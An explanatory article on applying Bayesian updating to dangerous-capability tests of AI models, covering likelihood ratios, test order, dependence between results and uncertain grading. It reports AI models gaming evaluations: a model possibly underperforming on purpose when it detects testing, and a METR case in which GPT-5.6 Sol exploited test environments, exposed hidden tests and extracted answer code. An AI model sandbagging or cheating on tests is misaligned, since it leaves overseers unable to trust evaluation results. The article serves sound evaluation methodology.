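# Bayesian updating on dangerous-capability tests when results arrive in different orders and the model changes

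## What the developer is estimating, and what a test result says about it

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Some tests are automated sets of tasks. In others, experts spend days trying to get the model to do harmful work. Results arrive over weeks, and developers often change the model in the meantime through further training, new tools or stronger safeguards. A developer can use Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical method for revising a probability as evidence comes in, to keep a running estimate of how likely the model is to have a dangerous capability.

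Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety plans that rely on dangerous-capability tests, as Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Under these plans, developers treat a model that doesn't show dangerous capabilities in the tests as unlikely to be dangerous.

### The claim under test

The claim "our model can take over a company's network" could refer to the chance that one attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of several does. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a single attempt succeeds perhaps 30% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in three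 attempts and 97% in ten. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a paper on how language models learn to reason, uses "accuracy" for the chance p of success in one attempt and "capability" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Accuracy is the more relevant measure when the first failure would set off an alarm, and capability is more relevant when the intruder can keep retrying.

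Test results also depend on how much computing effort testers allow. They measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed Drew Breunig's observation that in the AISI data, the model did better the more the institute spent on tokens. Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) under the same name and reports success in 6 of 10 attempts. At the usual 95% level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could by itself be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and luck is a poor explanation for both results.

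The claim also includes who is using the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno asks evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the bottleneck that the model removes. In one biology study he cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. He also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on finishing the multistage work. "The model helps novices make viruses" is too broad a claim because it covers both writing a protocol and doing the laboratory work, and the results for those two tasks differed.

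A capability hypothesis (H) is the claim that a named model version, with stated tools and effort, can do a dangerous task at or above a stated success rate. A model version is one fixed set of weights (the numbers set by training) together with its tools, computing budget and prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Changing any of these makes a new version, but changing what a tester types does not, because that is part of the test.

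Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw the boundary more narrowly. They identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts and surrounding software as background conditions. They think most practitioners work with a generous notion of ability, on which a model can do X if there are *some* conditions in which it reliably does X. They also call the choice of boundary largely conventional, and allow that whatever evaluators hold fixed throughout may as well count as part of the model. The wide definition of a version suits a developer keeping a running probability, since a new tool can shift the success rate as much as new training can. Also, no finite run of failures is strong evidence against the claim that a model reliably does X under some conditions or other.

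### Odds and likelihood ratios

In an invented example, version 1 of a model has a command line and can use ten million tokens on each attempt. H is the claim that this version, with a skilled user, completes a simulated takeover of a company network in at least one attempt in ten. The developer starts with a probability of 0.20 for H, which is called the prior. The probability after a test result is called the posterior.

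The developer has two tests. Test A, an automated suite, comes out positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Test B, a red-team exercise in which experts play the attacker, comes out positive with probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. These figures are made up. A positive result on either test raises the probability that the capability is present, and a negative result lowers it.

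The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* bases the calculation on conditional probability. The probability of H given some evidence is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the developer knows equally little about each of 100 versions, 20 of which have the capability. Test A comes out positive on 16 of those 20 and on 16 of the 80 that lack it. Half of the 32 positives are correct, so a positive result raises the developer's probability that a version has the capability from 0.20 to 0.50.

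Odds make this quicker. The odds on H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. For a positive on test A the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the probability is 0.50 again.

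| Result | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| B positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.64 |
| B negative | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.08 |

A positive result from the red team is stronger evidence than one from the suite because the red team seldom raises a false alarm. A negative result is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from the suite, which misses the capability less often. A single score for each test's quality would not show these differences.

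The strength of a test result as evidence depends only on the ratio of its probability if the model is dangerous to its probability if the model is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so a result that is equally likely under both hypotheses supports neither. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to the attack success rate, which red teams commonly publish. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, neither its success nor its failure is evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

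### Why a negative result is usually weaker than it looks

A test result shows the performance that testers managed to get out of a model. Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out the model's best performance, and it can fall far short of that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

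The weights had not changed, but by the definition above the scaffolding made a new version, so it is important to be clear about which version H describes. A developer worried about outside attackers has to specify the attackers' tools and effort in H, then estimate how often its own testers, with fewer tools and less effort, would miss what the attackers would find.

Weak elicitation can make a negative result less informative without changing the strength of a positive one. Suppose that careless prompting halves the chance of a positive on test A whether or not H is true, to 0.4 and 0.1. A positive still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the ratio for a negative goes from 0.25 to 0.6/0.9, about 0.67. A negative now leaves the probability of H at 0.14 instead of 0.06. It has lost most of its value as reassurance, and the developer could not tell this from the result alone.

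Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. To conclude from a negative result that a model is safe, a developer must assume that it has thought of all the relevant routes to harm, that any model capable of the real task would pass the safe proxy task used in its place, and that its elicitation was adequate. They think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, particularly if its testers can fine-tune the model and use a copy without safety training while the public cannot. They see no way at present to justify assuming full elicitation for a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester found or underperform on purpose. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend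 these assumptions.

Their argument is sound against anyone who treats a clean result as proof, but a negative result still lowers the probability of H whenever it was more likely with H false. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how much a clean result can lower a probability. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1% against one of 0.5% is about 0.07, which lowers a prior of 0.20 for the higher rate to about 0.02. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same prior falls only to 0.16. These harm rates apply to one fixed way of prompting, though. The worry in the GPT-4 Turbo case is that someone else will use a different way, which more prompts of the old kind do not test.

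A positive result can also be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart treat a completed task as conclusive evidence of the capability, but Harding and Sharadin argue that a model that has memorised a test's answers succeeds by coincidence. They cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. Their remedy is to alter the question, once in a way that should change the answer and once in a way that should not. Coincidental success is much less likely in a 32-step intrusion than in a multiple-choice quiz, so a developer should expect a much lower false-alarm rate from the intrusion test.

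### A score needs a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that evaluators always rely on a theory of how ability produces answers and rarely state it. Evaluators who average the right answers treat every question as equally informative. With item response theory, which comes from educational testing, they infer a hidden ability and give more credit for hard questions. With cognitive diagnostic models, they estimate which separate skills a test-taker has mastered, allowing for slips (a wrong answer despite the skill) and guesses (a right answer without it).

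If H means "has the skill", a test with slip probability s and guess probability g has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/g for a positive result and s/(1 − g) for a negative result. In the example, test A has s = 0.2 and g = 0.2, and test B has s = 0.3 and g = 0.1.

To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, with many rewordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories. Plain averages and item response theory produced mostly the same rankings. But under item response theory, one model that was equally accurate on two tasks got a lower ability score on the task with easier questions. Estimates of the models' social reasoning were also much higher when the analysis could attribute some errors to a separate skill, knowledge of the world. None of the tasks tested dangerous capabilities, and Jo and Wilson present the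 experiment as a proof of concept. Still, a developer testing whether a model has the skills for an intrusion also has to choose a theory for interpreting its answers.

Jo and Wilson also warn that human testing treats errors as random noise, whereas a language model's errors often come from the phrasing, the sampling settings or the surrounding context, and so push many answers in the same direction. This affects every likelihood above. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed, and whether the conclusion would still hold under a different theory.

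### Where the likelihoods could come from

Kaur recommends estimating the probability of a positive result if H is true with a positive control, which means running the test on a reference model known to have the capability and counting how often the result is positive. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost none report the rate. Even a reported rate may overstate how often the test would detect the capability in the model of interest, because that model might detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform where the reference model did not.

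A small number of control runs also gives an imprecise estimate of a test's detection rate. If test A detects the capability in 8 of 10 control runs, the estimated rate is 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. Across that range, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.2, the probability of H after a negative result could be between about 0.01 and 0.15.

The probability of a positive if H is false is harder to estimate, since someone must first establish that a reference model lacks the capability, which is the original problem again. Kaur's fallback is an upper bound on the rate, which errs on the side of giving a clean result too little weight. Any threshold adds a further difficulty, because this probability is an average over all the ways H could be false, weighted by how plausible the developer finds each one. Suppose a test consists of ten independent attempts at the takeover,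 and one success makes it positive. A version that succeeds 10% of the time, just enough to make H true, gives a positive with probability 0.65. H is false for a version that succeeds 9% of the time, which gives a positive with probability 0.61, and for one that succeeds 1% of the time, which does so with probability 0.10. The weights have to come from expert judgement, and a developer would do better to carry a range through the calculation than a single number.

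### Order, dependence and version

Even with good likelihoods, a series of results raises three questions that people easily run together.

The first question is whether the order in which results arrive matters. Suppose suite A comes back positive on Monday and the red team reports a negative on Thursday. Would the developer end the week with a different probability if the red team had reported first?

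Dependence between results comes from what they have in common, regardless of which came first. If suite A comes back positive twice, the developer may multiply the odds by 4 a second time only if the second run adds new evidence. It might not, because a fault in the scoring software could have produced both positives.

If the developer retrains the model on Tuesday, Monday's positive result is about version 1 and Thursday's negative result is about version 2. Before combining them, the developer has to estimate how likely it is that the retraining added or removed the capability.

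## Why order does not matter for one unchanged model

If the developer does not change version 1 during the week, the order in which results arrive does not affect the final probability. Suppose the suite, test A, comes back negative and the red team, test B, comes back positive. The prior for H is 0.20, so the odds start at 0.25. If A's result arrives first, its likelihood ratio of 0.25 lowers the odds to 0.0625, a probability of 5.9%. B's ratio of 7 then raises them to 0.4375, or 30.4%. If B's result arrives first, the odds rise to 1.75, or 63.6%, and A's negative result then lowers them to 0.4375.

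The order does affect the developer's probability in the middle of the week. A developer that has to decide on Wednesday whether to release the model will base the decision on a probability of 6% under one order and 64% under the other. By Friday it has the same evidence, and so the same probability, under both orders.

This calculation treats each test's ratio as fixed, whatever the other test found. Order would not matter even if that were wrong.

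### The proof from the chain rule

The chain rule says that the probability of two results together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Either result can go first, since "E1 and E2" means the same as "E2 and E1". So if H is true,

P(E1|H) × P(E2|E1, H) = P(E2|H) × P(E1|E2, H).

Here P(E1|H) is the probability of E1 if H is true, and P(E2|E1, H) is the probability of E2 if H is true and E1 has already happened. The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. A developer who updates on E1 and then on E2 multiplies the prior odds by

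[P(E1|H) × P(E2|E1, H)] / [P(E1|not H) × P(E2|E1, not H)].

The top line is the left-hand side of the equation for H, and the bottom line is the left-hand side of the equation for not H. Replacing each with its right-hand side gives the multiplier for the opposite order, so the final odds are the same. With more than two results, the developer can reach any order by swapping neighbouring results, and no swap changes the product.

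Bayes' theorem also follows from the fact that the product rule can be written in either order. *Deriving laws from ordering relations* obtains the theorem by setting the two versions equal and rearranging.

The proof does not assume that the results are independent, although many accounts do. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, shows that updating on independent experiments one at a time gives the same answer as updating on them all at once. He recommends treating dependent experiments as a single, more complex experiment. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, also assume independence when they calculate that a rapid Covid test and a PCR test, with both required to be positive, detect 63% of infections whichever goes first. The 63% figure depends on that assumption, but the two orders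 would still detect the same share of infections without it.

The proof does require the developer to judge the second result in the light of the first, using P(E2|E1, H) and not simply P(E2|H).

Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, calls order-independence folklore that authors rarely make explicit, and contrasts it with how people take in information. Someone who hears "Alice is sick" and then "Bob visits Alice" may think Bob is kind, but may think less well of him if the sentences come in the reverse order. Which report a safety committee reads first could sway it similarly. Having a language model weigh the reports might not help, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that such models favour the later of two messages.

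### What dependence changes

Two results are conditionally independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both when H is known to be true and when H is known to be false.

Suppose the red team borrowed some of its tasks from the suite. A model that did badly on those tasks the first time will probably do badly on them again. Say that after a negative on A, the probability of a positive on B falls from 0.7 to 0.5 if H is true, and from 0.1 to 0.05 if H is false. The negative on A still takes the odds to 0.0625. The positive on B now has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10, so the odds become 0.625 and the probability 38.5%.

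If B reports first, its positive result raises the odds of H to 1.75. The developer then needs the probability of a negative result on A given the positive result on B. By the chain rule, this is 0.2 × 0.5/0.7, or 0.143, if H is true, and 0.8 × 0.05/0.1, or 0.4, if H is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.357, which lowers the odds to 0.625, so the probability of H is again 38.5%.

The two orders agree because they select the same versions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 versions have the capability. Test A is negative on 40 of those 200 and on 640 of the other 800. Among these A-negative versions, test B is positive on 20 that have the capability and 32 that don't. A developer who sorts by B first finds 140 positives with the capability and 80 without it, of which 20 and 32, respectively, are negative on A. Either order leaves the same 52 versions, 20 of which have the capability.

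A developer who overlooks the dependence and multiplies the separate ratios gets 30.4% in either order. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) describes how PROSPECTOR, an early expert system, used this shortcut. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but that result is only correct if the test results are conditionally independent given H and given not H. Getting the same answer in both orders therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct.

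The error can be in either direction. If, when H is true, B is positive 70% of the time overall and 50% of the time after a negative on A, then it must be positive 75% of the time after a positive on A. When H is false, the same reasoning gives 30% after a positive on A. The four possible pairs of results then compare as follows.

| Test A | Test B | Correct probability of H | Multiplying the separate ratios |
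|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Positive | Negative | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Positive | Positive | 71.4% | 87.5% |
| Negative | Negative | 3.2% | 2.0% |

In this pattern, which Pokharel and colleagues call positive dependence, the second test detects a larger share of the true cases that the first test caught than of those it missed. In this example, the shortcut overstates the evidence whenever the tests agree, so two positives look too alarming and two negatives too reassuring. It also gives too little weight to a red-team success that follows a clean run of the suite.

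Agreement can also be stronger evidence than the shortcut implies. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on evidence in criminal trials, describes a witness whose story clears the defendant but is odd enough to sound made up. If a second, independent witness tells the same story, the two together may count for more than the sum of their separate contributions, because two liars would be unlikely to both invent it.

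In a DNA example from *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) calculate how strongly a blood stain's profile points to one population over others. The correct likelihood ratio is about 302, but multiplying the ratios for the separate genetic markers gives a much smaller figure. They add that ignoring dependence can make evidence look either more or less incriminating than it is. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) explains that this product rule fails when the markers share some unobserved influence besides the hypothesis under test.

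### Dependence from a broad hypothesis

Results can be dependent even when nothing in the testing connects them. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) considers two measurements of the same physical quantity. If the true value is known exactly, the errors are independent and one measurement doesn't help predict the other. If all anyone knows is that the quantity does *not* have some particular value, the measurements are dependent, because the first gives evidence about the true value, and so about the second measurement.

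H has this difficulty because it is a claim about a threshold. It is false whether the model succeeds 9% of the time or 1% of the time, but the ten-attempt test described earlier gives a positive with probability 0.61 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. If the developer finds the two equally plausible, the average probability of a positive when H is false is 0.35. A positive makes the 9% version more plausible, so the probability of a second positive when H is false rises to 0.54. Squaring 0.35 would therefore understate the probability of two false positives, and two positives would seem to support H more strongly than they do.

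The developer can avoid this by spreading its probability over success rates, updating that distribution, and calculating the total probability of rates at or above 10% only at the end. For a fixed success rate, it is much more plausible that separate attempts by one version are independent.

Dependence between different tests has to be measured. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, compared a model that assumed conditional independence with the results of five diagnostic tests. The model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* handles such dependence with the chain rule, estimating each later test's accuracy separately for each result of the earlier tests.

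A developer could do the same by running both tests on the same reference models and recording the results in pairs. Separate detection rates for A and B, however precise, don't show whether the two tests miss the same models. However, this method needs many reference models. If A misses the capability 20% of the time, ten capable models will give about two negatives on A, far too few to estimate how often B detects the capability when A has missed it.

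### The order in which the tests take place

The order in which a fixed set of results is processed does not matter. But running the tests in a different order could produce different results or change what the results mean.

Mortera and Thompson illustrate this with a hypothetical murder closely based on a California case. Police arrest a man running from a park with the victim's blood on his clothes. He says he only witnessed the stabbing and that the killer was Samoan, a description that fits about 1% of local people. According to a DNA report, another blood stain at the scene came from someone whose profile is about 300 times more likely in a Samoan than in someone from another group. If he described the killer before learning of the report, he made a risky claim that the DNA supported, but if he already knew about the report, he could have made up a story to fit it.

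The Bayesian network for this case, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others, starts from even odds on guilt. The other evidence raises the probability of guilt to 97%. The man's statement raises it to 99%, and the DNA report lowers it to 84%. If he did not know about the report, the probability falls to 36%, but if he did know, it rises above 90%.

What the speaker knew when he made his statement is also evidence, and it changes the probability that he would have made it. Once the network includes that fact, an analyst can enter all the evidence in any order and reach the same answer.

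The suite's result can also affect the red team. If its members learn that the suite found nothing, they may give up sooner, or they may go straight for whatever the suite failed to cover. Either way, the developer would need a different probability for a positive on B than if the red team had started without knowing the result. Mortera and Thompson report an earlier analysis by Thompson in which the case against a defendant was strongest when the forensic scientist's conclusion did not depend on the eyewitness's. They suggest keeping potentially biasing information from the people who collect and interpret data. For an AI developer, this would mean withholding the suite's score from the red team. The drawback is that a red team that knows where the suite came close to a success might find the capability sooner. A developer that does share the score should record this and account for it in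 the likelihoods.

### When the developer can keep only the counts

Suppose version 1 makes ten attempts at the takeover and succeeds three times. Does it matter which three?

Exchangeability is the judgement that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable, so the sequence success, failure, failure is as likely as failure, failure, success. It differs from order-independence, which means that the developer reaches the same beliefs whatever order they process the observed results in. Order-independence holds for any set of results about an unchanged model, provided the developer keeps track of which result is which. Exchangeability, however, is an assumption about a particular series of attempts and can be false.

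Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows what assuming exchangeability implies. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem for a series that could go on forever. Informally, if each attempt is a success or a failure, anyone who judges such a series exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes that the attempts have a fixed but unknown success rate, that they are independent once that rate is known, and that some probability distribution describes what the rate might be.

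Exchangeable attempts are usually not independent for someone who doesn't know the success rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model's success rate is 30% and an 80% chance that it is 1%. The first attempt then has a 6.8% chance of success. If it succeeds, the higher rate becomes much more plausible, and the chance that the second attempt succeeds rises to 26.6%. Yet a success followed by a failure has the same probability as a failure followed by a success, about 5.0%, and both leave the developer 84% sure of the higher rate.

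Order also does not matter when the rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). As Blomstedt and colleagues explain, r successes in J attempts turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α + r, β + J − r). This update depends on the numbers of successes and attempts, not on the order of the results. A developer who starts by treating all rates as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), and sees three successes in ten attempts ends with Beta(4, 8). The developer's probability that the next attempt succeeds is then 4/12, or one in three.

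The developer can keep only the counts if the attempts use the same version and the same task, each attempt starts afresh, and the testers are not getting better at it. An automated suite can come close to meeting these conditions, but a red team usually can't because its members learn. If a red team's only successes are the last three of ten attempts, it has probably found a technique that works, and the next attempt has a better than one-in-three chance of success. The total of three successes doesn't show this. Successes may also come in clusters, as in the Klotz model, where each outcome depends on the one before.

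The order in which the developer processes results still does not matter when there is learning across attempts. The developer can process "attempt 9 succeeded" before "attempt 2 failed" and reach the same posterior, as long as it keeps the attempt numbers and uses likelihoods that account for the learning.

A total can also mislead when it combines results from different tests. "One positive and one negative" describes both of the first two rows of the table above, but their correct probabilities are 38.5% and 26.3%. Jacobs recommends storing evidence as a multiset, which records how many times each item occurs but not the order. The developer would have to label each item with the test it came from.

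### When one result replaces another

Caticha attributes order-independence to a special circumstance in which one experiment's result neither revises another's nor makes it obsolete. Two runs of a test measure separate quantities, even if testers give them the same name, and the second run cannot revise the first run's result or make it obsolete.

Order matters when a later report corrects an earlier one, because the correction replaces the earlier result. Suppose A comes back negative on Monday, and on Wednesday the developer finds a fault in the scoring program and changes the result to positive. The developer should drop the negative and update on the positive alone, which raises its probability from the prior of 0.20 to 0.50. If it treats the correction as a second test, it multiplies the odds by 0.25 and then by 4, and returns to 0.20. If the original result had been positive and the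 correction negative, the correct probability would have been 0.059.

Retraining, by contrast, leaves Monday's result true of version 1.

Caticha warns that order may matter for methods that handle other kinds of information, where one item can override another. Jeffrey conditioning is one such method. It updates beliefs when a result has become more or less probable but not certain, and Blomstedt and colleagues note that its answer can depend on the order.

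## Results that are themselves in doubt

Testers can't always tell whether a result is positive or negative. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

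METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same testing software.

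| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this scoring puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives full credit for answers that the model may only have copied. Discarding them leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

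METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model falls short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, which a developer can settle in advance by stating in H whether an exploit counts. The developer may still be unsure whether a particular attempt was an exploit or legitimate work. If it then scores the attempt as a success or a failure, it overstates its certainty.

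### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey conditioning, or Jeffrey's rule, deals with this kind of doubt. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it in 1965, using the example of seeing a colour by candlelight. Suppose version 1 has attempted one of the suite's tasks, and nobody is sure what to make of the transcript. Let E be the claim that the transcript shows a real success, meaning that the model did the task as set. Jeffrey's rule is

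P′(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not E) × P′(not E),

where P is the developer's probability before anyone reads the transcript and P′ is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 0.5 for E, the claim that there was a real success. It would put H at 0.35 if it were certain of E and at 0.05 if it were certain E was false, so H starts at 0.20, as in the earlier examples. After a junior reviewer reads the transcript, the developer raises E to 0.6. The probability of H becomes 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.23. If the review had made the developer certain of E, H would have risen to 0.35, as under ordinary updating.

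The rule requires that reading the transcript change only the probability of E, leaving P(H|E) and P(H|not E) unchanged. Wagner calls this the rigidity condition in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. The condition would fail if the reviewer noticed that the model might have got its answer by breaking into the scoring server. That wouldn't be a real success at the task, but it would be evidence that the model can break into networks, so P(H|not E) would rise. If it rose to 0.30, the probability of H would be 33% instead of 23%.

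A senior reviewer then reads the transcript too, and the developer raises the probability of E from 0.6 to 0.9, which raises the probability of H to 32%. If the senior reviewer reports first and the developer then lowers the probability of E to the junior reviewer's 0.6, the probability of H rises to 32% and then falls to 23%. The final probability of H depends only on the last report, because each new probability for E replaces the one before.

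Wagner cites a 1982 proof by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell that updates which set fixed probabilities give the same answer in either order exactly when neither update changes the probabilities the other sets. Updates from two reviewers of the same transcript don't meet this condition unless the reviewers agree. Updates from reviewers of separate transcripts usually don't meet it either, because a real success in one transcript makes H more probable, which makes a real success in the other more probable.

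### What each reviewer adds

The problem comes from treating 0.6 and 0.9 as a record of what each reviewer found. Wagner recounts that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out this mistake to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, explaining that a new probability for E reflects all the evidence so far. If the junior reviewer reports first, going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the odds on E from 1 to 1.5, which is mild support. If the junior reviewer reports second, going from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the odds from 9 to 1.5, which is fairly strong evidence against a real success.

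Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended Jeffrey's rule by arguing that reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them, so the different answers come from different information.

In 1978 Hartry Field had already reformulated the rule so that its inputs leave out the old evidence. The input for each experience is a Bayes factor, the number by which that experience multiplies the odds on E. Field expressed the strength of an experience as a quantity α. For a yes-or-no claim like E, an experience of strength α multiplies the odds by e^(2α), so the strengths of successive experiences add up. If the junior reviewer's factor is 1.5 (α about 0.20) and the senior reviewer's is 6 (α about 0.90), together they multiply the odds on E by 9 in either order.

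| First to report | Input | H after one report | H after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Probabilities, 0.6 then 0.9 | 23% | 32% |
| Senior | Probabilities, 0.9 then 0.6 | 32% | 23% |
| Junior | Bayes factors, 1.5 then 6 | 23% | 32% |
| Senior | Bayes factors, 6 then 1.5 | 31% | 32% |

Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, concludes that the worry about order was unjustified. Wagner counts two people as having learned the same thing when their Bayes factors are the same, even if they end with different probabilities. If each experience keeps its Bayes factors when the order is reversed, the final probabilities agree. For updates on two different claims, Wagner also proved that the final probabilities agree only if the factors match, provided every combination of the claims being true or false is possible.

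Ratios of probabilities can't replace ratios of odds here, although Jeffrey once proposed that. The junior reviewer multiplies the probability of E by 1.2 and that of not-E by 0.8, and the senior reviewer then multiplies them by 1.5 and 0.25. If the senior reviewer goes first with the same multipliers, the probabilities become 0.75 for E and 0.125 for not-E, which don't add up to 1. Wagner found the same fault in Jeffrey's worked example and reports that Jeffrey later fixed it by rescaling.

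Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's defence fails because it exposes a defect in the inputs to Jeffrey's rule. The input to an ordinary update, such as "test A was negative", carries the same information wherever it falls in the sequence, but on Lange's account the information carried by "E now has probability 0.6" depends on its position. Cassell concludes that the rule is defective, either because its inputs don't commute or because they are the wrong kind of input.

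Cassell's complaint is serious for a developer keeping records, because a note that a reviewer was "90% sure" is of little use a month later unless someone also wrote down how sure the reviewer was beforehand. A recorded Bayes factor, such as a reviewer's judgment that the transcript was six times as likely if the success was real as if it was faked, can go into the calculation at any point. People find it easier to say how sure they are than to estimate a Bayes factor, so the developer can instead ask reviewers for their odds before and after reading the transcript, then divide the later odds by the earlier ones.

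Field's version also has a problem, which Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980. If an experience always has the same strength, repeating it drives the probability towards 1. A reviewer who read the same transcript ten times, with a factor of 1.5 each time, would take E from 50% to 98% without learning anything new. Wagner keeps Field's formula but drops the assumption that an experience has a fixed strength. The factor measures what the reviewer has learned, so a rereading that teaches nothing has a factor of 1.

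A reviewer's experience alone therefore doesn't determine the factor for their report. If a forged log file fools both reviewers, the senior reviewer's agreement is worth much less than a factor of 6 once the junior reviewer has reported. As with any dependent results, the developer has to judge the second report in light of the first.

### A grader that turns out to be faulty

Developers often use a program, which may itself be a language model, to grade transcripts. Suppose the grader returns "real" on Monday and the developer gives this a factor of 6, which raises E to 86% and H to 31%. On Friday an engineer discovers that the grader has been returning "real" for every transcript. The developer should move H back to 20%, because the verdict provided no evidence.

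Jeffrey's rule, with only the probability of E as its input, doesn't return the developer to 20% when it learns that the grader was faulty. Before the verdict, a fault in the grader had no bearing on whether this attempt was a real success. The rule keeps the two independent afterwards, so learning of the fault leaves the probability of H at 31%. A developer that knew about the fault before Monday would have ignored the verdict and stayed at 20%.

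In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Jonathan Weisberg uses cases like this to pose a dilemma between holism and order-independence. Holism is the principle that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs, here beliefs about the grader. Under holism, a developer that trusts the grader should use a factor of 6, and a developer that doesn't should use a factor of 1. Order-independence requires the same factor in both cases. A developer that always uses 6 gets the same wrong answer, 31%, in both orders.

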